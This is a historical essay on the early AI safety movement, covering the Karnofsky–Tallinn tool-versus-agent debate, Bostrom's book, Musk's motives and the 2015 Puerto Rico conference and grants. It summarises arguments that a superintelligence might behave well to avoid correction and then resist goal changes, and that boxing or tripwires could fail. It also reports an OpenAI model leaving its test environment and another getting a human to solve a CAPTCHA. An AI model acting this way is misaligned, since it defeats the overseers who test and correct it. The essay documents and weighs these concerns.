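Karnofsky asked which part worried Tallinn, who named the prediction function. Tallinn wanted to know what would stop the machine from doing damage while it worked on a really hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It might, for example, take over more and more matter to compute with. Karnofsky saw no such risk in a formula that turned data into predictions, since computers evaluate complicated formulas all the time without interfering in the world. He was right about the program as he had written it, because it had no way to acquire anything, but that didn't show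 that anyone could build a powerful predictor that simple.

Tallinn had a better reply, which was that anyone who had the tool could turn it into an agent with a few extra lines of code. They could add a loop that asked the tool for the best action, carried it out and then asked again. In his example, the loop kept asking what data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably work.

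The owner would also ask the tool how to improve its own code. Tallinn expected developers to try this early, especially if they had competitors, because the group with the best predictor would win and any time the machine spent waiting for a human would be wasted. He pointed out that programmers already use compilers, which translate code for a machine, to compile new versions of the compilers themselves.

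Karnofsky wasn't sure that the tool would find anything to improve. He argued that evolution had developed human prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and that a machine that copied the result onto faster hardware could not repeat those trials. Tallinn answered that evolution had worked with poor materials and selected for survival rather than clear thinking, so there should be plenty left to fix. By late June, Karnofsky gave a substantial probability to both possibilities.

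He was more confident about how the tool's owners would behave. He wrote that a greedy owner would be extremely dangerous, but would immediately pursue superweapons and ignore any theory about how to make AI friendly. A responsible owner would keep using it as a tool. In either case, nobody would need the theory the institute was trying to develop.

This leaves out the owners in between. A company might mean well, have competitors, and believe its system was safe enough to act without supervision. Such a company would build agents and badly need to know how to make them safe.

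By the end, each man thought the other was relying on too many assumptions. Tallinn said Karnofsky's argument worked only if the first powerful AI was a tool, had no side effects, and was never used to build another kind of AI. If each of these is 90% likely, given the ones before it, there is about a 73% chance that all three hold, which leaves a 27% chance that the institute's work could matter. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10%.

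Karnofsky replied that any prediction can be split into enough steps to look like a long chain. He thought the institute's work would be useful only if more specialised AI had not already made it obsolete, if "friendliness" was a meaningful idea, and if the first powerful AI was an agent. If each condition has an even chance, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. As with the intelligence explosion, the result depended on the probabilities each man chose.

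Tallinn and Karnofsky hardly disagreed about when human-level AI might arrive. Tallinn thought there was at least a 10% chance of it within two decades, and Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable.

### What would have changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky told Tallinn that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". Six weeks of emails did not persuade him, and in 2011 there was no sign of such a consensus.

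The two conditions were more closely related than they seem. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that he had accepted the basic logic since 2007. Very powerful AI seemed possible, and he saw no particular reason to assume that its aims would match human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so what mattered most to him was that nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that a topic this important must have experts somewhere, and that if they kept quiet, they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give.

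The distinction between tools and agents then looked like a good candidate for the missing counterargument. His friends in technical fields found it intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters could explain to his satisfaction why AI would have to be an agent. He was partly guessing at what experts who had not spoken up believed. The 2011 email supports this later recollection, since it already lists the opinion of better-informed people as something that would sway him.

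Tallinn had met the same silence and kept reading. Karnofsky's rule is usually safer, because there are many more clever people with bad ideas than neglected people with good ones. It fails when experts have never considered the question, and an outsider can't tell whether they are silent for that reason or because they have a good answer. The way to find out was to ask AI researchers for their counterarguments, which Karnofsky's team did not start doing in earnest until 2014.

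### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

Karnofsky published his full case, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012 on Less Wrong, an online forum where the institute's supporters would see it. Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He also thought its work would probably have no effect, but that if it did have one, it would make a catastrophe more likely.

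He asked readers to imagine that the institute had designed an AI it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the AI on and let it reshape the world. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor, about cryptography, where researchers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice.

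A tool would avoid that bet. People could look at its reasoning, test its suggestions, and use it to work out how to build a safe agent if they wanted one. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily do so, and that people should expect the same of powerful AI by default. He thought the institute was promoting the more dangerous design by concentrating on agents. He also argued that the future of AI was so hard to foresee that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would probably prove irrelevant, and he again put the chance above 90%.

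Karnofsky's objections differed from the usual reasons for dismissing AI risk, which were that powerful AI was too far off to worry about or would be less powerful than the institute claimed. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only objections.

Karnofsky then argued that the institute's claims were so important that it should have been able to win impressive endorsements if it argued them well. Supporters pointed him to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had watched both men speak at Singularity Summits and thought that neither shared the institute's views. Thiel seemed to want innovation to go faster. That matches what Thiel was saying in 2007 and 2009, and Karnofsky noticed it while Thiel was still a donor.

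The institute's achievements did not impress Karnofsky either. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on the subject and enjoyed them, but he said that good essays about basketball don't show that the author can play. He wanted the institute to test itself by doing something that outsiders would recognise as hard. A year earlier he had suggested to Tallinn that it develop commercial software, such as speech recognition. Tallinn had replied that nobody asks for a cure for a terminal disease to also be useful for something else.

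In 2009 somebody had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its budget for the year.

Many supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. By this reasoning, a gift with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives saves ten thousand on average. If an evaluator discovers that the charity is a thousand times less likely to succeed than it seemed, the gift still saves ten lives on average, so almost nothing an evaluator could learn about the charity would count against it.

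Yudkowsky himself had named this trap "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if the victim refuses. Karnofsky rejected the argument and pointed out that the institute's leaders did too. Tallinn didn't make that argument either, since he thought the danger was quite likely.

Karnofsky still considered reducing extinction risks a promising area for philanthropy. He advised donors who cared about it to put their money into a fund and wait for better organisations to appear. He also promised to read an official reply from the institute of up to 50,000 words. He thanked Amodei and Cari Tuna, among others, for comments on a draft. Three years later, Tuna was funding research on AI risk.

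### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, accepted much of the criticism of its management. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that when he started there as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. In May 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky that the institute's people were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. These descriptions could both be accurate, because Tallinn was judging the staff's thinking rather than the institute's management. Muehlhauser had since introduced a strategic plan, a donor database and proper bookkeeping, all of which he said came straight from a beginners' guide to running a nonprofit. He also said the institute had never tried very hard to get endorsements.

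Yudkowsky answered the tool argument in June 2012, beginning with the program Karnofsky had sketched. He argued that no machine could check every possible action, and that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner would need clever ways of searching, and for hard problems it would have to invent new ones. His example was Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A machine that could do better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be far less simple and predictable than a formula.

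Yudkowsky also thought that showing the user a plan was much harder than it sounded. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicted would cure cancer, and no human could check the prediction. If its designers then scored it on how well the user understood the plan, or how pleased the user was, it could get high scores in ways they never intended. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports, truthfully, that he will soon die whatever he does. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

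Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much the same experts as a safe agent, so the institute's work would be useful either way. This is plausible, but also very convenient for the institute. Karnofsky replied that the more broadly an organisation defines its mission, the more impressive it has to be before donors should trust it.

The two men also disagreed about whether people could see why a powerful AI had made a recommendation. Karnofsky thought that programmers had a good record of making software understandable. Yudkowsky mentioned the program that won Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict how viewers would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it had made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its builders could.

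Yudkowsky found Karnofsky's description of ordinary software too selective. Cars adjust their own brakes, factory robots move without human approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. He argued that people notice the software that prompts them for advice, but most software acts without it because human advice is slow and often adds little. Muehlhauser added in July that six careful teams might build tools, but a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had already written that security measures were the way to stop reckless developers, who would not use a theory of friendliness even if they had one.

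### How the tool argument has fared

Later critics focused on incentives. A 2014 post, *Tools want to become agents*, pointed out that someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants it to make good use of all available resources, including the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be for the owner to turn the tool into an agent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that tools that leave every action to people would lose out to agents, which would be more intelligent and more commercially valuable. By 2016, Karnofsky himself was giving the tool argument much less weight.

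Events have mostly gone against it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are deliberately making their systems act more independently because customers want it and it is profitable. Its examples of models taking the initiative include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and another OpenAI model, which worked out how to get a human to solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out. Yudkowsky is not a neutral judge of his own old argument, but companies do now sell agents.

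Developers build current systems much as the 2011 emails described. The underlying language models first learn to predict text from a large, fixed collection, much like Karnofsky's predictor. Developers then train the models further and run them in a loop that carries out what they propose and feeds back the results. Karnofsky largely anticipated what would come first, and Tallinn largely anticipated that people would then use it to build systems that act. In 2011 Karnofsky wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies did find the idea very tempting, and driverless taxis now choose their routes and drive them.

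Tallinn was also right about competition. In 2026 he told Manifold that the leading companies were in a cutthroat race, and that there was explicit demand inside them to use their AI to speed up development of the next version. Karnofsky's argument had left out companies like these, which mean well but have competitors.

Some of what he wrote in 2012 has held up better. He expected people to learn about AI by experimenting with it, and developers have been able to study misbehaving agents long before anyone built a machine that could reshape the world. He also doubted that the institute, now called MIRI, would produce a usable theory. MIRI wants AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem, so in its own view nobody has yet found the solution it was raising money to look for in 2012.

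## Did Bostrom's book persuade Elon Musk?

Elon Musk was worried about AI before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, so the book can't have started his concern. His worry seems to have begun in a conversation with Demis Hassabis, who was building AI at DeepMind. The book probably made his worry more precise, and it certainly gave him something to recommend.

The usual story begins on the weekend of August 2–3, 2014, when Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet he said he hoped humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this looked more and more likely. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Five months later Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety.

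Reporters immediately linked the book to Musk's worry about AI. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, wrote for ABC News that Musk had made his comments after reading it. Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* inferred from the two tweets that the book had affected him deeply. But people often recommend a book because they already agree with it.

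### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, started from the familiar premises that people owe their dominance to intelligence, and that a machine could become more intelligent than people while having almost any goal. The fate of people would then depend on the machine, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. The machine would have reason to keep its goal unchanged, so it might behave well to avoid correction while it was weak, then stop once nobody could correct it. Its makers therefore couldn't rely on tests. They would probably get only one chance, because a hostile superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goal. Bostrom called the task of governing what such a machine does the "control problem", and he wanted people to solve it before they built one.

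Most of these ideas were already in Yudkowsky's essays. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Bostrom did not intend the book to be deeply original, and that his contribution was to apply the standards of analytic philosophy to disorganized ideas from the edge of academia.

His treatment of the intelligence explosion is a good example. In his model, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", which is how hard it is to improve. If the system does most of the work itself, the effort is proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Yudkowsky's *k* had combined how much work an AI does on itself with how hard the remaining work is. Bostrom separated them, so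 a reader who shared Hanson's or Drexler's doubts could assume a slower explosion and still follow the rest of the book.

Bostrom also gave a chapter to worlds with many competing AIs, and part of another to the tool AI that Karnofsky had proposed. He divided methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do, such as sealing it off from the world or fitting tripwires, and those that shape its goals, and he described how each method could fail. He also discussed races between developers, which Karnofsky had mostly left out of his argument with Tallinn.

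The book's tone was different too. Bostrom wrote that many of his points were probably wrong, and that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. He avoided the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations. He thought an intelligence explosion deserved serious study even if its probability was only moderately small. That claim is much easier to accept than Tallinn's double-digit estimate.

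For a busy person, the most useful thing Bostrom's book added may have been convenience. Bostrom made the case in 260 pages, while Yudkowsky's version had taken Tallinn most of a year to read. Bostrom was also an Oxford professor published by Oxford University Press, and The New Yorker reported that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important, so someone who was afraid of looking foolish could now cite it.

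### A warning at the rocket factory

Musk had met Hassabis at a conference in 2012, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk. Hassabis then visited SpaceX, where Musk told him that people living on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to this list of threats, because machines could become superintelligent and might decide to get rid of people. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep watch on it.

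Business Insider's summary of a New York Times investigation gives a sharper version of the warning, in which Hassabis said the Mars plan would work only if AI stayed behind, since it could destroy the colony too. This is a good objection, because distance would protect colonists from an asteroid or a nuclear war on Earth but not from a superintelligence that could build a rocket and follow them.

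Musk already cared about human extinction and was spending heavily on a plan to survive it when Hassabis pointed out a danger that the plan didn't cover. Musk seems to have taken the argument seriously within minutes, whereas Tallinn had spent months looking for errors in it before accepting it. Hassabis himself probably impressed Musk as much as the reasoning did, because he was trying to build the machine he was warning about.

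Musk does not seem to have accepted the whole objection. He told Isaacson in 2023 that, with AI coming, getting to Mars was "far more pressing". But a colony would be a refuge from AI only if the AI had no reason to go there.

The story depends mainly on the two men's memories, and it makes both look good. But Musk had given the same motive much earlier, when he said on CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, Vicarious was aiming for human-level vision, language and control of movement.

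Buying shares in DeepMind was an odd way to guard against it, because the money helped it grow. Thiel invested too, and someone who only wanted a profit could have made the same purchase. Musk's actions at the end of 2013 are better evidence of his motives. When he heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind, he and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise enough money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call with Hassabis. Isaacson quotes Musk as telling Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Larry Page, Google's co-founder. The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

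Most investors would be delighted to sell to Google, but Musk plainly cared about something else. He was afraid of who would control AI, which wasn't quite the danger Bostrom described. Bostrom's main fear was that nobody would be able to control it.

At times Musk expressed both fears together. In *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, Vance describes a dinner at which Musk said he was kept awake by the thought that Page might be building robots capable of destroying humanity. Musk said Page was a close friend and meant well, but "he could produce something evil by accident". Vance doesn't date the dinner, but it took place before Musk agreed to cooperate with Vance's biography of him. The two then had dinner once a month while Vance did his research, and the biography appeared in 2015. The dinner Vance describes therefore probably happened before *Superintelligence* was published, but it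 could have been later.

Fortune's claim that investing in DeepMind first made Musk worry about AI is therefore nearly right, although the worry came shortly before the investment.

### From *The Terminator* to utility functions

Emerj, a website about AI in business, collected Musk's public statements on the danger and put them in order. These are the main ones from 2014:

- **April 12:** In a filmed conversation for Inc. magazine, Musk and the investor Steve Jurvetson joked about *The Terminator*. Jurvetson mentioned that the SpaceX data centre had "Cyberdyne Systems", named after the company behind the murderous AI in those films.
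- **June 17:** On CNBC, Musk explained his investments and called AI dangerous, which surprised the hosts. He mentioned *The Terminator* again, half joking. When they asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know.
- **August 2–3:** He recommended Bostrom's book and compared AI with nuclear weapons.
- **October 6:** At a Vanity Fair event, he said machine intelligence was advancing much faster than almost anyone realised, even in Silicon Valley. He was worried about a superintelligence that improved itself and had a harmful "utility function", the rule that defines what a system is trying to achieve. If its job was to get rid of spam email, it might conclude that the best way was to get rid of humans.
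- **October 24:** At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and that he was inclined to favour national and international regulation.

The June interview rules out the simplest version of the usual story. Musk had publicly called AI dangerous, and had already spent money because of that concern, more than six weeks before he tweeted about the book.

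The change in Musk's comments between June and October is the best evidence that the book affected him. In June, he referred to a film and had no suggestions. By October, he could describe a mechanism and had a policy to propose. His spam example closely resembles what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would hate.

But he could have learned this elsewhere. Yudkowsky had been writing about utility functions and self-improvement for years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported in October that Musk had also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book by the documentary maker James Barrat that made much the same case for general readers. He seems to have recommended both books on the same weekend, in the series of tweets in TechYes' *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is ‘potentially more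 dangerous than nukes’*. Nobody knows which he read first. The format may also explain some of the change, since a short television interview with startled hosts was a poor place to discuss utility functions.

In October, Musk claimed that AI progress was much faster than people realised. He almost certainly did not get this idea from Bostrom, who had been careful not to say that a breakthrough was close. He is more likely to have got it from watching the companies he had invested in.

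Other people were also trying to make the subject respectable that year. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a 2014 article on AI risk that Tegmark wrote with Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Tegmark believes the article set off the media coverage in which Musk, Bill Gates and others spoke up, and that Bostrom's book then added to the debate. He has an obvious reason to overestimate his article's influence, but Musk would have risked less by speaking out after Hawking than before him.

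### Did Musk help to write it?

In a post on September 14, 2026, Musk rejected the usual story that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* persuaded him. Express News' *اے آئی کا بڑھتا خطرہ* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he complained that people kept misunderstanding his connection with the book. He wrote that he had contributed to it, that Bostrom thanked him by name in the foreword, and that "I was thinking about AI safety long before 2014".

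In the acknowledgments, Bostrom credits Musk and about sixty others, including Hassabis, Tallinn, Tegmark and Yudkowsky, with "extensive discussions" that helped to clarify his thinking. Musk is not among the eleven people Bostrom thanks for especially detailed comments. So the two men had talked about the subject, but "contributed" suggests a larger role than Bostrom credited him with.

The acknowledgments are still strong evidence against the idea that Musk read the book in August and was persuaded by it. Bostrom must have written them before the book went to press, so he and Musk had been in contact by the first half of 2014 at the latest. Musk tweeted his recommendation when the American edition was not due until September. He already knew Bostrom by then and had discussed the subject with him.

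Bostrom could still have influenced Musk in person. The date of their first conversation isn't publicly known, but if they first talked in 2012 or 2013, Bostrom may have played a larger part in Musk's early concern than the story about Hassabis suggests.

The record suggests that Musk had been thinking about AI safety for about two years before 2014, which he may count as "long before." He has also claimed a much older interest in AI. At Stanford in October 2015, he recalled that as a student he had picked it out as one of five things that would greatly affect humanity, along with the internet, sustainable energy, life on other planets and genetics. He called AI and genetics double-edged. But thinking a technology will be important is different from fearing it, and he built companies around the internet, energy and space travel long before he put money into AI.

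### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a different account of his motives under oath. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded as a nonprofit in 2015, for abandoning its original mission. On April 28, 2026, he told a jury in Oakland, California, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) explains the word as an accusation that Musk favoured humans over future digital life.

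Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* gives more of the exchange as Musk remembered it. He asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk told him that was insane, and Page then called him a "speciesist".

Tegmark, who was there, gives the most precise date for the quarrel, July 18, 2015. He says it happened at a party in the Napa Valley given by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, where Page and Musk argued into the early hours in front of a growing crowd. Business Insider (2023), again drawing on the New York Times, also places the argument in Napa in 2015, at a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. Musk turned 44 on June 28, so a party in mid-July is plausible. Musk also gave the year as 2015 in his testimony.

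Isaacson places the argument between Musk and Page at a birthday party in Napa in 2013. He may have the wrong year, or they may have had much the same argument twice, since he also says that Musk kept raising the subject during late-night conversations at Page's house. Tegmark's date is safer because he published it only two years after the party, before the lawsuits over OpenAI.

If Tegmark is right, the insult came six months after Musk pledged the $10 million and nearly a year after he recommended *Superintelligence*, so it can't explain either. It could have contributed to the founding of OpenAI later in 2015, but it was not the whole reason, because Musk had been trying to keep AI out of Page's hands since the end of 2013.

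The accounts also disagree about what Page believed. At the undated dinner with Vance, Musk complained that Page assumed machines would always do what people told them. In Tegmark's version, Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people did not try to stop or enslave it, and Musk kept asking Page why he was so confident that it would not destroy everything people care about. Musk testified that Page did not mind if everyone died. Page may have said all of these things on different occasions, but the version Musk told the jury is the harshest and was the most useful to him.

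Musk was asking for more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and his case was stronger if the jury believed he had started OpenAI out of fear for humanity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt also questioned Musk's claim to have met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, asking whether anyone except Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Isaacson's 2023 account of the meeting quotes only Musk. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) concludes that the questioning cast some doubt on Musk's version of events.

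Savitt's suggestion fits the way Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, but Musk could have both wanted control and been afraid. Someone who sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone might well prefer to be in charge of it himself. The testimony adds little about when he became worried. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he told jurors he had been "extremely concerned" about AI for a long time. The June 2014 CNBC interview is better evidence of his early concern, because he had no lawsuit to win at the time.

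Musk has since moved some way towards Page's view. At the party in 2015, Page had argued that if life was ever to spread through the galaxy, it would have to be digital. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk gave his old warning a more hopeful meaning. He suggested that humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond the Earth, but said he was still concerned about safety.

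### What the book probably changed

In January and February 2015, Musk twice recommended long articles on superintelligence from the humorous blog Wait But Why, and called the first a good primer. *Superintelligence* was useful to him in the same way, because he could tell millions of followers that AI was dangerous and refer them to an Oxford philosopher for the reasons. According to Emerj, his tweet probably helped sell the book, and he may well have improved its reputation more than it influenced his beliefs.

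The book may also have changed what Musk thought money could do. For about two years, his response to the danger was to buy shares in AI companies and try to keep one of them away from Google. Both make sense if the main concern is who will own the technology. Bostrom presented control as an unsolved research problem that would be hard even for well-meaning owners, and a donor can pay for research. At a conference in China in March 2015, Musk compared AI with nuclear energy, which is easy to release and very difficult to contain. He said people should put far more effort into making AI safe than into making it more advanced. These remarks are much closer to Bostrom's argument than anything Musk is known to have said before the book came out.

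But until 2014 Musk also had few places to send such a donation. MIRI was one, and he isn't known to have supported it. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, opened that spring, and by the end of the year it was preparing to bring leading AI researchers together to discuss the problem. Musk may have needed Bostrom to convince him that the research was worth funding, or he may have been waiting for someone credible to ask him for money.

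## What did the Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 grants do?

After Musk tweeted about *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark contacted him, and within weeks they were discussing money. Their talks led to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and to Musk's pledge of $10 million, which paid for most of the first formal round of grants for AI safety research. Musk said he gave because leading AI researchers supported the work, but he had offered the money before the conference.

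### Tallinn's hour on Skype

As Tegmark tells it, he had worried since age 14, when he learned about the nuclear arms race, that technology was growing in power faster than people were learning to manage it. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything unless he had seriously considered what he could do about it. He and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a nonprofit during his book tour that January. She wanted a name as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". Bostrom's group was already called the Future of Humanity Institute, so they settled on the Future of Life Institute (FLI). On January 22 they persuaded the physicist Anthony Aguirre to join them.

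The following week Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, just after Google bought it for about $650 million, and left thinking it might succeed in building general AI. The next evening he described his plan to Tallinn over Skype, and within an hour Tallinn had agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a graduate student at Harvard, was the last founder to join, and the group celebrated the institute's incorporation on May 23, 2014.

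Tallinn had read for most of a year before giving $5,000, but this time he took only an hour. He had accepted the argument long before, so he only had to decide whether to trust Tegmark, who was a friend.

Tegmark contacted Musk after the August 2 tweet, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join the institute's scientific advisory board, attend its conference, and possibly fund a research programme that the institute would announce there. He also advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded at Cambridge (CSER, 2015).

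Bostrom's book led Musk to say publicly that he was worried, whether or not it changed his beliefs, and that gave Tegmark a reason to call him. Tallinn later said that Musk had become interested in AI risk without his help. That may well be true, but Tallinn had more to do with Musk's gift than this suggests, because he had funded the organisation that gave Musk something to fund.

### Three days without journalists

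In October 2014 Musk spoke at MIT for an hour about space. When a student asked about AI at the end, Musk made his remark about "summoning the demon", and most reporters covered nothing else. Tegmark thought such coverage would set researchers against each other, so he and the other organisers kept journalists out of the conference and applied the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

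The conference took place in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 79 participants and thanks Tallinn for funding the event single-handedly.

AI researchers had mostly dismissed the subject when Tallinn began reading about it, so it mattered who organised the conference. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee, along with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. With these colleagues involved, researchers could accept the invitation without worrying much about looking foolish.

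The programme also made it easy to come. Only one of the five main sessions was about an intelligence explosion. The others were an overview and discussions of the economy, the route to human-level AI, and law and ethics, including who should be liable when a driverless car crashes. The organisers asked speakers on human-level AI to leave what would happen afterwards for a later session. On two afternoons they left more than two hours free for the beach and small discussions.

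"Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" took place on Sunday afternoon. The program listed Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, as speakers. Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and Shane Legg also joined the panel. Legg, who was at DeepMind, had argued with Yudkowsky about Friendly AI in 2008. Because of the Chatham House Rule, there is no public record of what they said to each other.

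Tegmark wanted people to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start immediately. Russell and volunteers had already collected ideas in a draft document, which the participants helped finish.

### A letter that almost anyone could sign

The organisers also passed round an open letter, and Tegmark recalls that almost everyone signed it. In the text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories agreed that AI research was making steady progress, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

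The strongest warning in the letter is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk". The signatories did not call for regulation or a slower pace, and they did not estimate when human-level AI might arrive. The attached list of research priorities went further by including work on systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

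CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed more than 70 signatories on January 11, and by the end of the year it had over 8,600. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks. LeCun has often dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, yet he and Yudkowsky both signed.

The letter is weak evidence that AI researchers believed in AI risk, because someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could still want a driverless car to do what its passengers intend. But after January 2015 it was hard to claim that no serious researcher saw anything worth studying. The letter provided part of the expert support that Karnofsky had found missing in 2011.

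### Which came first, the researchers or the money?

FLI announced Musk's gift on January 15. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money that day. Kumar (2015), in the institute's July press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that seeing the researchers' widespread agreement had "moved" Musk to start the programme.

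Tegmark gives a different order of events. He reached Musk on a bad phone line on December 27, 2014, six days before the conference opened. Musk began by saying, "I don't think this is gonna work." He feared that a safety programme would create a false sense of security, letting reckless researchers press ahead while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark talked about the benefits of making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it. After the call cut out, Musk emailed that the documents looked fine and that he would give $5 million over three years. He then added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

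Nobody had yet signed the letter at the conference, so the signatures can't be why Musk made the offer. Tegmark's version is probably right, because he quotes the email and gives its date. He also had no obvious reason to invent an order of events that contradicts his own institute's press release.

The researchers' support could still have mattered in other ways. Musk already knew Hassabis, who was on the organising committee, and had seen the plans before he made the offer. He also seems to have overcome his doubts when he and Tegmark discussed how the programme could draw more researchers into the field. Gaining researchers' support was a large part of what he hoped the money would do.

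Musk had made no public promise, so he could have changed his mind if the conference had gone badly. He nearly postponed the announcement for an unrelated reason. Tegmark had planned it for 7 p.m. on Sunday, January 4. Fifteen minutes before they were due to leave for the session, Musk's assistant called to say that he might not be able to make it. SpaceX was two days from a launch and hoped to land part of a rocket on a ship for the first time, and its staff didn't want Musk making other news. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want publicity either. Musk announced a large donation to the room without naming a figure, and Tegmark asked everyone to keep it secret until after the launch.

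Musk was already worried about AI and had offered to fund the work before the conference. At the conference, he learned that leading researchers would support it in public. Their support gave him a good occasion to announce the gift and a more respectable reason for it than his own fears.

### Three hundred applications

FLI planned to award about $6 million of Musk's money in a first round and keep about $4 million for later. Researchers could apply from January 22 (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*) and had until March 1 to send a short proposal. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications requesting a total of around $100 million, which FLI later gave as $105 million. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals by May 17.

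On July 1 FLI announced 37 awards, worth about $7 million, from Musk and Open Philanthropy. About one applicant in eight had succeeded. These were the largest awards:

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
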